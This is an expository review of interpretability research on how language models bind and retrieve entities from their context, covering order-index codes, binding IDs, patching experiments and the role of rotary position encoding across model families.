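# How language models use order of mention to retrieve entities from their context

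## Retrieving an entity by its place in a list

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Some of the information it needs comes from training, and the rest appears only in its context, the text it has just read. To use the context, the model has to work out which things in it belong together, which researchers call binding. The problem predates language models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger note in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that it was a central issue for the neural network models of cognition of the 1980s.

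Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, study binding with a simple task. A prompt says that the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M and the map is in Box H, then ends with "Box Z contains the". The right next token is "coffee". Grammar doesn't help the model choose it, because "stone" and "map" would fit just as well, and training doesn't help much, because the letters are arbitrary and the pairing changes from prompt to prompt. The model needs a key, a piece of information that it can get from the final "Box Z" and that marks "coffee", and no other object, in the list.

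Feng and Steinhardt (2024) state in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that in any context describing more than one entity, the model must connect each attribute to the right one. The same problem arises with configuration files and with constraints that a user sets over a long conversation. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can hold. They tested 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters. The number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could register.

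An entity group is a clause that links entities, such as "the coffee is in Box Z". If the question is "What is in Box Z?", the query entity is Box Z, the entity named in the question, and the target entity is coffee, the correct answer. The question "Which box is the coffee in?" reverses these roles. A group can also contain three entities, as in a clause about a musician who plays a certain style on a certain instrument.

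### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe the vector that each token carries from layer to layer as its residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

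new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time, while attention moves information between tokens. Both add to the residual stream, so later layers can still use what an early layer added. The model predicts the next token from the last token's residual stream after the final layer. In the box prompt, the last token is the final "the", so information about coffee has to reach that token.

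Attention heads do the carrying, and each layer has many of them. Take a head at the last token, t, and some earlier token, s. The head multiplies the residual stream of t by a learned matrix to get a query vector, q. It multiplies the residual stream of s by two other learned matrices to get a key vector, k, and a value vector, v. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length d:

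score(t, s) = q · k / √d

The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head computes such a score for every token up to t, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, passes it through one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of t. Query and key therefore settle where the head looks, and the value settles what it brings back. (A query vector and a query entity are different things, although the first often carries information about the second.)

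An attention head can read only from its own token and earlier ones. In "The coffee is in Box Z", no information from the token "Z" can enter the residual stream of "coffee", because "Z" comes later.

To retrieve "coffee", some head at the last token must produce a query that matches the key at "coffee" better than the keys at "stone" and "map". Researchers have to examine the vectors to find out what that query and that key have in common. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the attention score is a single number, which doesn't show how the two tokens interact.

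One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. A probe for order might take the vector of a box letter and predict whether the letter belongs to the first, second or third group by computing a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates for each option. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the vectors contain information about order in a form that is easy to extract.

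Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. Dai and colleagues applied PCA to the vectors of the queried box letters from 1,000 prompts, kept the first two directions, and colored each point by the group its box came from. If points of one color cluster together even though their letters and objects differ, the vectors encode something about order.

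A model's code for first, second and third varies along only a few of the several thousand available directions, much as an elevator in a three-dimensional building moves along only one. Those few directions form the order subspace. It is called low-rank because the rank of a subspace is its number of directions.

Neither tool shows that the model uses the information a researcher finds with it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own plots, since a vector could encode the order of the boxes without affecting the answer. Testing for an effect requires changing the vector and checking whether the output changes.

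### Words, token position and order

Much of the research tries to separate three properties of an entity that tend to change together in a list: which word it is, its token position, and which group it belongs to, called its order index. In the box prompt, the word "stone" is the ninth token, if each word and the comma count as one, and it belongs to the second group.

Replacing the stone in Box M with a boot in Box C changes the words but not the order index, because the boot is also second. To change only the token position, Dai and colleagues put filler words such as "I will find out that" in front of the list. These five words move "stone" from the ninth token to the fourteenth, but it stays in the second group. Swapping the first two clauses keeps the stone in Box M but changes its order index from second to first.

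Transformers get information about token position from their positional encoding, a part of the architecture that makes attention sensitive to position. No comparable part supplies the order index, so a model that has one must compute it from the text.

Prakash and colleagues describe the index as marking whether an entity is the first or second of its type, regardless of the word used, so a story has a first character and a first object. In simple lists, counting names gives the same index as counting facts, but the two differ in an example from Zhou (2026), *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*: "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each of three models, when the question was about someone in Carol's place, the model's internal state was closer to the typical state for the second fact than to the one for the third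 in more than 96% of cases. The index therefore seems to count facts, at least at the point where the model has read the question and is about to answer.

### Three ways to find the answer

Zhou compares the model to a listener who has heard what Alice eats and then what Bob eats. When asked about Bob, the listener can look for either the fact about Bob or the second fact. Language models appear to have both options, and a third, less obvious one. Lee and colleagues define each option by the information the model keeps between reading the question and retrieving the answer. Here, the groups are numbered 1 to n, and the question names the query entity of group g.

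In order-based retrieval, the model keeps the number g and returns the target entity of whichever group has that order index, regardless of the names in the group. Papers call this the positional mechanism, a slightly unfortunate name because "position" here means a place among groups, not among tokens.

In content-based retrieval, or the lexical mechanism, the model uses the identity of the query entity to find the group that contains it, then returns that entity's partner. Lee and colleagues call this perhaps the most intuitive mechanism.

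In pointer-based retrieval, or the reflexive mechanism, the model uses a pointer to the target entity itself. This sounds circular, because to have such a pointer the model must in some sense have already found the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain why the mechanism might exist anyway. Take "Tim loves tea". If the question is what Tim loves, content-based retrieval can work, because "tea" comes after "Tim". The token "tea" can therefore carry a copy of Tim's identity, and an attention head can find "tea" by matching that copy. If the question is who loves tea, content-based retrieval can't work, because the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" and so its token can't carry information about tea. Instead, the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and uses it to find "Tim". The coffee prompt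 is a case of this kind, since "coffee" comes before the Z.

On any ordinary prompt, all three methods return the same answer, so a model's accuracy doesn't show which one it used. In their slides for *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stays above 98% as lists grow, even though models rely less on order.

### Telling them apart with two prompts

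The standard way to separate the three is patching, also called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, an original and a counterfactual, and saves the internal vectors from the counterfactual run. The experimenter then reruns the original prompt, replacing one of its vectors with the corresponding counterfactual vector. If the answer changes, the replaced vector mattered, and the new answer is a clue to what it contained.

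A good pair of prompts makes each hypothesis predict a different answer, but such pairs are hard to design. The slides include an example with two groups. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale and Joe loves jam. In the counterfactual, Joe loves tea and Ann loves pie. Both prompts ask what Ann loves. If a vector patched from the counterfactual into the original carries "second", the model will answer jam. If it carries "Ann", the model will answer ale, but it would also answer ale if the patch did nothing, so this pair can't distinguish those two cases.

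The pair in *Mixing Mechanisms* avoids this by using four groups and asking about different people:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second group | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third group | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth group | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

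Without patching, the model answers "tea" to the original and "pie" to the counterfactual. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the last token's vector from the counterfactual run, at a layer where the model has processed the question but not yet retrieved the answer, and patch it into the original run. If the vector encodes the order index, the model answers "jam", because Ann's group is second in the counterfactual and Joe's group, which contains jam, is second in the original. If the vector encodes Ann's identity, the model looks up Ann in the original and answers "ale". If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie", which belongs to Pete in the original. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

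Jam is the wrong answer to both prompts, so a model would produce it only by combining the place from one list with the contents of the other.

Researchers repeat this over many generated pairs and count the outcomes. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, use a version with objects in boxes, with 1,000 pairs per task for most of their models. Their lists have 20 groups, so many possible answers match none of the four predictions, and they record these as "unknown". These answers are still informative because they can help distinguish a model that picks the group next to the predicted one from a model that picks at random.

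One weakness of this design is that pie is both what a pointer would give and the counterfactual answer, so the patched vector might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues check this by changing the counterfactual so that its answer is a word that appears nowhere in the original, such as "cod". A finished answer would come out as "cod", but a pointer to cod would have nothing to point at. In Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, the absent word did not come out when they patched at the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The second result shows that the model can output words missing from its context, and together the two results make a fairly convincing case for a pointer.

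A more general limitation is that the patch replaces the whole vector, so it transfers any order index, name and pointer in it together. The answer shows only which of these had the most influence. The model could answer "jam" even if the vector contained Ann's name.

This pair also doesn't separate order from token position. Joe's group is second in the original, and Ann's is second in the counterfactual. If each name is a single token, the two groups also begin at the same token position, so a model that used token position would answer "jam" too. Ruling this out requires filler words, or something similar, to shift the token positions.

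If the model keeps answering "jam" and filler words make no difference, then it has numbered the groups even though the text contains no numbers. How does it write the order index onto each group's tokens as it reads them? How does the last token get the right index, and how does an attention head match that index to the token that holds the answer? Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that the order signal blurs in the middle of long lists, so where does order-based retrieval fail, and what does the model use instead?

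## The evidence for a low-rank order code

The search for an order index began with the more general question of how a model marks two words as belonging together. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed an answer that much of the later work starts from. On their account, the model attaches matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the two members of a pair. When a question mentions Alice, the model finds Alice's tag and returns the attribute whose tag matches.

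### Content plus a tag

In the main task, the model is told that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, it has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall from training that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok.

Feng and Steinhardt treat the vector at each name and each country as a sum of two parts:

vector at the name in pair k = content of the name + name tag k

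vector at the country in pair k = content of the country + country tag k

The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model matches them. "Vector" here means the token's residual stream at all layers, because the experiments replaced all layers at once.

If the vectors have this form, replacing one with a vector from the same place in another prompt should change the model's answers predictably. For example, a second prompt might begin with Carol, who lives in the capital city of Italy. The vector at "Italy" should contain Italy's content and the country tag of the first pair. If it replaces the vector at "France", the model should answer that Alice lives in Rome and Bob still lives in Bangkok. Such swaps had the predicted effect in LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the model answered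 correctly about the new person. When asked about the old one, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the candidate answers.

Feng and Steinhardt then tested token position. LLaMA models use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position only when an attention head compares a query with a key. An experimenter can therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. They gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until the names had swapped places. If the model paired names with countries by token position, this should have swapped its answers for Alice and Bob, but the probabilities hardly changed. Shifting a country to a later position made it slightly more likely as the answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general bias toward later tokens and correct their accuracy figures for it.

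A tag never occurs without content, so they could only measure differences between tags. They averaged the vectors of countries in the second pair over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first pair. The countries vary across samples, so their content averages out and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand. The same procedure works for the names. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the original prompt, so a successful swap should bring it to zero.

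| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for tags. If each edit had merely damaged the vectors, two edits together would not have restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

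Feng and Steinhardt also tested which vectors can serve as tags. In LLaMA-13B, they removed the difference between the tags of two pairs, which reduced the model to guessing. They then added new tags, each a weighted sum of two measured differences, one between the first and second tags and one between the first and third. They fixed one pair's tag and varied the other's over a grid. Accuracy was near 50% when the two tags were close together and high when they were far apart. The same pattern held for sums well outside the region between the three original tags. The tags therefore occupy a continuous space in which the model confuses nearby tags but easily distinguishes distant ones.

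Tags measured on one task also work on others, though less accurately. On the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%, tags measured on that task gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about people and fruit gave 80%, and tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71%. The effect of exchanging tags grew with model size in both families tested, LLaMA and Pythia. One exception was a multiple-choice task where the prompt assigns letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative". The model tested on it stored the letter directly at the option's last tokens, without an abstract tag in between.

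These results don't establish what the tags encode. Feng and Steinhardt number the tags only as labels, and their theory would work equally well if the model picked tags arbitrarily. There are some hints that the tags encode order. The difference they measured contains, by construction, whatever distinguishes second pairs from first pairs on average. Tags also transferred almost perfectly, at 87%, from sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", where all the names come before all the countries. This wording still matches the first name with the first country, as the original does. But so did all these tasks, so the experiments couldn't distinguish an arbitrary pair label from an order index.

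### One direction among thousands

Dai and colleagues looked directly for a code for order. Each of their 1,000 prompts lists seven objects in seven boxes. At each layer, they took the vector of the box letter in the final question rather than in the list.

For each layer they stacked these vectors into a matrix M with one row per prompt and d columns, where d is the length of the residual stream. PCA factors the matrix as

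M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the PCA directions, in order. Dai and colleagues kept the first c columns and called the resulting d × c matrix B. They used c = 2 for their plots.

In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the first direction reflected order, although it could have reflected the letters and objects, which also differ between prompts. At layer 8 of 32, for instance, the points for the seven groups line up along this direction from first to seventh. In the early and late layers, they are mixed together.

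As a check, Dai and colleagues used partial least squares, which, unlike PCA, uses the order labels to find the direction that best tracks them. Its first direction and the first PCA direction both predicted the order index almost perfectly. Independent component analysis, another unsupervised method, gave similar results. The order axis is therefore not specific to PCA, although Dai and colleagues say they have no theory of why PCA finds it.

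### Moving a question along the axis

To find out whether the model uses the axis, they edited it. They took prompts that ask about the first box, changed the vector x at the box letter in the question, and let the model continue. With shapes that fit, the edit is

x* = x + αB(Bᵀx + βv)

The paper prints the two transposes the other way round, but the dimensions then don't match for a B with d rows and c columns. The product Bᵀx gives the coordinates of x in the order subspace. The term βv adds β steps of size v along the order axis, with β running from 0 to 6. Multiplying by B converts the result back into a vector of length d, and α scales the whole change. For Llama2-7B, Dai and colleagues made the edit at layer 8 with a step of 2.5 and a scale of 3.0, and set the second coordinate to a fixed value.

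Because the columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1, the effect on the order axis is easy to work out. If x has coordinate z there, the edited vector has

z* = (1 + α)z + αβv = 4z + 7.5β

Each step therefore moves the vector by 7.5 units. Taken literally, the formula also quadruples the existing coordinate, so it is not a pure shift.

In one of their prompts, Box Z holds the coffee. The stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat follow in other boxes. The question is always about Box Z.

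| Steps | Object at the intended place | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The direction comes from a thousand prompts with different contents, so it can't encode the word "stone". The edit specifies a position in the order of mention, and the model retrieves the object at that position in the current prompt.

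At three steps the model repeats "map" and skips "coat". Dai and colleagues explain this by the width of each group's region on the axis. Every order index covers a range of values, and a step of fixed size can leave a vector inside the same range or carry it over a narrow one. The paper prints 18 examples like this one, with six edited answers each. Of these 108 answers, 88 name the object at the intended place and the other 20 are all one place off. The examples are illustrations, so these counts don't give a success rate. But if the edit had simply confused the model, it would also have named distant objects. Of the 20 misses, 17 go too far, and none occur in the first two steps. This would happen if later groups lay closer together on the axis than earlier ones.

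The averages over 1,000 prompts follow the same pattern. Dai and colleagues tracked each object's logit, the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token. As the number of steps grows, the original object's logit falls, while every other object's logit rises and then falls, peaking at roughly the number of steps that matches its place. After three steps, the fourth object is the most common answer. Edits at layers 7 to 15 had the largest effect, and the plots also show order clearly at these layers.

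A second version of the edit drops the assumption of equal steps. Here Dai and colleagues measured how far each group actually lies from the first:

s(k) = average of Bᵀx for questions about group k − average of Bᵀx for questions about group 1

They then added this steering vector to a question about the first group:

x* = x + αBs(k)

This edit is a pure shift, so it avoids the stretching in the first formula. At a scale of 1.25, the vector for the fourth group again raised the fourth object's logit and its share of the answers. Because the two edits had similar effects, the first result is unlikely to depend on the exact form of the edit.

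Dai and colleagues obtained similar results when they repeated the box experiments with objects that people sell, apply, move, bring or push. They also found the axis in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, and edits along it changed the answers in all four. Float-7B is a Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, although Dai and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned on code. Its logits rose about twice as much as those of Llama2-7B, which they take as a sign that the fine-tuning strengthened the order subspace. But the comparison isn't clean, because they used a scale of 5.0 for Float-7B and 3.0 for Llama2-7B, so each step moved the vector 1.7 times as far in Float-7B.

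### Order, token position and distance

An axis that runs from the first group to the seventh could also encode token position, because later groups appear at later tokens. The box letter in the question is near the end of the prompt whichever box it names, so its own position can't produce the pattern. But its vector could contain the token position where that box appeared in the list. Dai and colleagues ran three controls to test this possibility.

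In the first control, they padded the list with copies of a fixed clause, such as "the PC is in Box Z". For example, one prompt could have two copies of this clause and then the apple's box, while another has one copy, then the apple's box, then the bell's box. The last box is at the same token position in both prompts, but counting only distinct boxes, it is second in the first prompt and third in the second. PCA on such prompts still found a direction along which order increases. If the model had counted every clause, including repeats, these boxes would all have had the same index, and there would have been no order to find. However, the prompts also differ in how much repetition they contain, and this control alone can't rule out that PCA picked that up.

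The second control avoids that problem by putting filler words in front of the list. Dai and colleagues varied the filler's length, from "OK" to "There is no particular reason", and computed rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities rise and fall together. The coordinate on the order axis correlated strongly with the order index but hardly at all with the filler's length.

Filler at the front moves all groups by the same amount, so it doesn't change their distances to the question, and the axis could still encode those distances. To partly address this, Dai and colleagues ran a third control, in which they inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first pair and the second, then made the usual edit. If one step along the axis meant a few tokens further on, it would now land among the interjections, where there is no object to return. The edits worked about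 as well as before.

Zhou tested distance more directly in three newer models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou measured how the vector at the prompt's last token changes when the question switches from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the last token's vector in a prompt with a new list of four facts made the model answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never did.

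Zhou then took changes measured on lists of equal-length facts and applied them to lists where longer clauses or filler lines altered the spacing. In some of these lists, the fact with the right order index was not the one at the right distance from the question. The models chose the fact with the right order index more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. Token distance therefore explains the code poorly in all three models, though the margin is much smaller in Llama.

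These experiments also give a measure of how low-rank the code is. The differences between four order indexes fit in at most three directions. Zhou computed three such directions from some lists and checked how much of the change in the last token's vector they covered in new ones, in terms of squared length:

| Three directions | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order directions from other lists | 69% | 33% | 52% |
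| Best possible for the new lists | 70% | 41% | 60% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three directions out of several thousand thus account for a large share of what changes with the question, and these directions are nearly the same from list to list. In Gemma, though, two thirds of the change lies outside them. Lee and colleagues studied attention and found a similar number of dimensions for order (two or three), along with nine or ten for the identity of words.

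An order code is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that token position doesn't matter, even though order has to come from positions somehow. Feng and Steinhardt changed a token's apparent position after the model had processed the list and computed the vectors. If the model had by then written "second" into the vector at "Bob", the index would move with the vector, and changing the apparent position of "Bob" would not erase it. The model may well need token positions to work out which group comes second. The experiment shows only that it no longer needs them to match the pairs. An order code would also account for the geometry of the tags. Neighboring groups are close together on an axis of order, and when Dai and colleagues' edits missed in the printed examples, the model's answer always came from a neighboring group.

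### Order without a relation

If the order index binds the coffee to Box Z, it might be present only when the text says that the coffee is in Box Z. Dai and colleagues tested this by rewriting their prompts so that objects and boxes appear in the usual order with no relation between them. One prompt mentions an apple, then Box E somewhere else, then the bell and Box F scattered around. They measured the order coordinates of objects and boxes in questions about each. The coordinates of an object and the box that followed it still correlated strongly, only slightly less than in ordinary prompts.

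So the axis mainly encodes order, regardless of whether two things belong together. In ordinary prompts this is enough to find the answer, because an object and its box usually have the same index. Dai and colleagues also tried lists in which several objects share a box, so that an object's index can differ from its box's. Objects still tended to lie closer on the axis to their own box than to other boxes. Distance along the first component also identified the true pairs better than distance along the second or third.

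*Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (2024), the first version of this work, called the discovery a binding ID subspace. Dai withdrew that version three days later, noting that the name might suggest a subspace that directly encodes binding, when the intended meaning was a basis from which the model forms binding IDs. The published version describes an ordering ID instead and presents it as a cause of binding behavior.

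Dai and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of their edit when they describe the edited model as binding Box Z to the stone. They changed one token in the question and left the vectors of the list alone, so the list still pairs Box Z with the coffee. The edit only changed which item the model retrieves. Feng and Steinhardt came closer to changing the binding, because they exchanged the tags of names and countries in the context itself.

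### What the edits left unexplained

The later paper *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on content-independent order codes as a common finding in research on binding. Dai and colleagues were more cautious and listed seven limitations, several of which affect how strong the evidence from the edits is.

The most important limitation is that they analyzed only the question, so their experiments can't show how the model encodes order while it reads the list, or how the index gets from there to the box letter at the end. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism that creates the order subspace or the circuit that uses it. They also inferred from the model's answers that the binding tag had changed, without observing the tag itself, so the link between their order axis and Feng and Steinhardt's tags is indirect.

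The experiments were also limited in scope. Every prompt came from a template. Dai and colleagues always asked for the object in a box or with a person, never for the box that holds an object. They used six relations but did not study how the verb affects the order subspace. Their edits also always moved from the first group toward later ones, so they don't show whether edits toward earlier groups work equally well.

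Seven pairs is a short list, too, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that in longer lists the order index alone predicts a model's answers poorly. A single axis also cannot represent a person who has one object and wants another. For such cases, Dai and colleagues later proposed a grid of entities by relations in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026).

Zhou found some evidence of when such codes arise by examining copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, saved during training. After 5 billion tokens, switching the question from one person to another changed the model's state in nearly the same way whichever of the two came first in the list, as if the state encoded the person. After 42 billion tokens, the change largely reversed when the two facts swapped positions in the list, as an order code requires. At that point the model answered only half of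 the questions correctly.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to match entities to attributes. The diversity of the training data determined whether binding tags appeared, and the architecture made no difference. Even plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, developed a signature of the tags. Memorizing which words go together is less effective when the data is varied, so a code that works for any words becomes more useful. That may explain why a model acquires such a code, but not how a trained transformer computes "second" when it reaches the stone in Box M.

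## How the order index is written onto tokens

In the box prompt, an attention head can find "stone" by its order index only if the key at that token includes the index. That key can depend only on the token itself and earlier ones, so the model has to count groups from the left.

Zhou found indirect support for this in the model's state at the end of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole list, so it could have numbered the facts from either end. Zhou shortened lists of eight facts and asked about the facts that remained. When the question switched from the first fact to, say, the third, the state changed in nearly the same direction regardless of how many facts followed (median cosine similarity 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). The spacing between neighboring facts depended on their distance from the start of the list, not from its end. Only the last fact of a shortened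 list deviated slightly.

### What the model has to count

In the sentences about Alice, Bob and Carol, the model counted groups by fact rather than by name. Zhou confirmed this with edits meant to move the model's state from one fact to another. When Zhou chose the edit by the order of the facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 65% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 34% and Llama-3.1-8B in 12%. When Zhou chose it by the order of the names, the models never gave the answer expected from that order.

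Periods could mark the groups here, and commas could do so in the box prompt. But the model does more than count commas if a result from Dai and colleagues holds up. In their padded prompts, repeated clauses did not seem to raise the count, although each added punctuation.

The most obvious method is a running count, in which each group reads the previous group's number and adds one. This is slow in a transformer because, as *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) points out, a token can't read a count that an earlier token is still computing in the same layer. Each time the count passes from one group to the next, it takes another layer, so a list of 20 groups would need 19 layers just to pass the count along. In the model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced, the order information on entity tokens matters for retrieval from about layer 12, when a running count would have reached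 only about the thirteenth group.

A transformer can also count in parallel. Suppose that a head at each group attends equally to the first token of the prompt and to every comma so far. After c commas, the first token receives this share of the attention:

weight = 1 / (c + 1)

The weight is 1 in the first group, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third, and one layer is enough to compute it. The gap between successive weights shrinks from 1/2 to 1/6 to 1/12, which would fit the hints that later groups lie closer together on the order axis. This only illustrates what attention can do, and nobody has shown that a model binds entities with such a head.

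According to *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Hasani and colleagues found that language models asked to count accumulate the count across layers and lose precision on large counts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports edits to the count in six open models. In three, shifting the vectors of all the items along the count directions, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer, but the same edit at the last token had little effect. These models seem to build up the count across the items and read it from them. The other three models didn't respond to the edit. An order index might arise in the same way, but these prompts asked for a total, and a box prompt doesn't.

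### Where position information comes from

Any such count has to start from token positions. Without a position encoding, the attention scores would be the same if the earlier tokens changed places. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), the method in the LLaMA models that Feng and Steinhardt studied. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If φ is the angle between the two vectors in one pair before the rotation, and θ is the pair's rotation per token, a query at position t and a key at position s contribute

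|q| |k| cos(φ + (t − s)θ)

to the attention score. Only the distance t − s matters. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly, and a constant called the base determines how slow the slowest are.

Because RoPE leaves the value vectors alone, position enters the residual stream only through its effect on where heads look.

Many newer models vary how they use RoPE across layers. Some of their layers use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Other layers, called global layers, can attend to the whole context, and in some models these have no position encoding (NoPE).

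A NoPE layer still gets some information about position. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain this with a simple case in which heads attend evenly. With a window of w tokens, each output is an average over the last w tokens. Two outputs that are d tokens apart share w − d of these tokens, so their similarity is about

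1 − d / w

and falls to zero once the windows no longer overlap. Later NoPE layers can use this similarity to favor recent tokens. Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models of 120 million and 350 million parameters, and it became stronger during training. Without windows, each output is an average over everything so far. This also carries some information about position, but it fades with length: the outputs at tokens 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their input.

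The two kinds of model may therefore encode different information about position. Dawes and colleagues cite Puvvada and colleagues, whose probes recovered a token's absolute position from models with NoPE in every layer but not from models that mix NoPE with sliding windows. An order index counts from the start of the list, so knowing how recent a token is helps less than knowing its absolute position.

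### Models that use order less

Enouen and Galhotra tested whether position encoding affects how models retrieve entities. They ran the patching test on 22 instruction-tuned models, using 29 tasks from Gur-Arieh and colleagues with 20 groups per list. For each model they pooled the answers and computed

r = order-based answers / (content-based answers + pointer-based answers)

Thirteen of the models apply RoPE the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids, which treat position differently in different layers. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all thirteen RoPE models and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. The table gives the extremes, the two models on either side of the gap, and one more hybrid.

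| Model | Type | Order | Content | Pointer | Other or no effect | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 29.2% | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoPE | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 35.4% | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 36.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Hybrid | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 16.9% | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4-2B | Hybrid | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 0.28 |

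Order was the most common of the three methods in every RoPE model and in none of the hybrids. But only four RoPE models gave more order-based answers than content-based and pointer-based answers combined, and in Llama-3.1-8B order led content by one percentage point. The gap between RoPE models and hybrids is also narrow and appears only in the pooled results. On some individual tasks, the models rank differently.

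The cause of the gap is unclear because the models differ in many other ways. Seven of the nine hybrids belong to Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families. Gemma 3 has RoPE in all its layers, with a base of 10,000 in the local layers and a million in the global ones, so missing position encoding can't explain its low ratios. The large base alone can't explain them either, because Qwen2.5 uses a base of a million throughout and has the three highest ratios overall. Size has no consistent effect. The largest Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models have the highest ratios in their families, but in Gemma 3 the ratio falls from 0.48 at 4 billion parameters to 0.34 at 27 billion.

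### Removing RoPE from the global layers

For a cleaner comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had trained for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. The models come in three designs, all with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The first uses global attention with RoPE in every layer. The second also uses RoPE in every layer, but alternates global layers with layers that use a 128-token sliding window. The third is the same as the second, but without RoPE in the global layers. Each design has two checkpoints, one after 100 billion tokens of training with a context of 16,000 tokens (16K) and one after 5 billion more with a context of 32,000 (32K).

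Enouen and Galhotra tested these models only on the box task, with 10,000 prompt pairs per model, because small models struggle with most of the other tasks. They also trained linear probes to predict a box's order index from the vector of its letter at layer 15, the last layer before retrieval. With 20 possible places, random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Context | Design | Order | Content | r | Probe accuracy for order |
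|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | RoPE | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| 16K | Windows, RoPE everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
| 16K | Windows, NoPE in global layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% |
| 32K | RoPE | 15.9% | 60.6% | 0.26 | 94.9% |
| 32K | Windows, RoPE everywhere | 16.2% | 57.5% | 0.27 | 92.7% |
| 32K | Windows, NoPE in global layers | 9.5% | 71.9% | 0.13 | 83.9% |

Removing RoPE from the global layers halved the ratio at both lengths, while sliding windows alone did not lower it. This is fairly good evidence that position encoding matters, although there is only one training run per design. But content-based answers outnumber order-based ones in all six rows, by three to one even in the small model with RoPE everywhere. Removing RoPE therefore increased a reliance on content that was already dominant. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the low ratios to a strong bias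 toward content in the box task.

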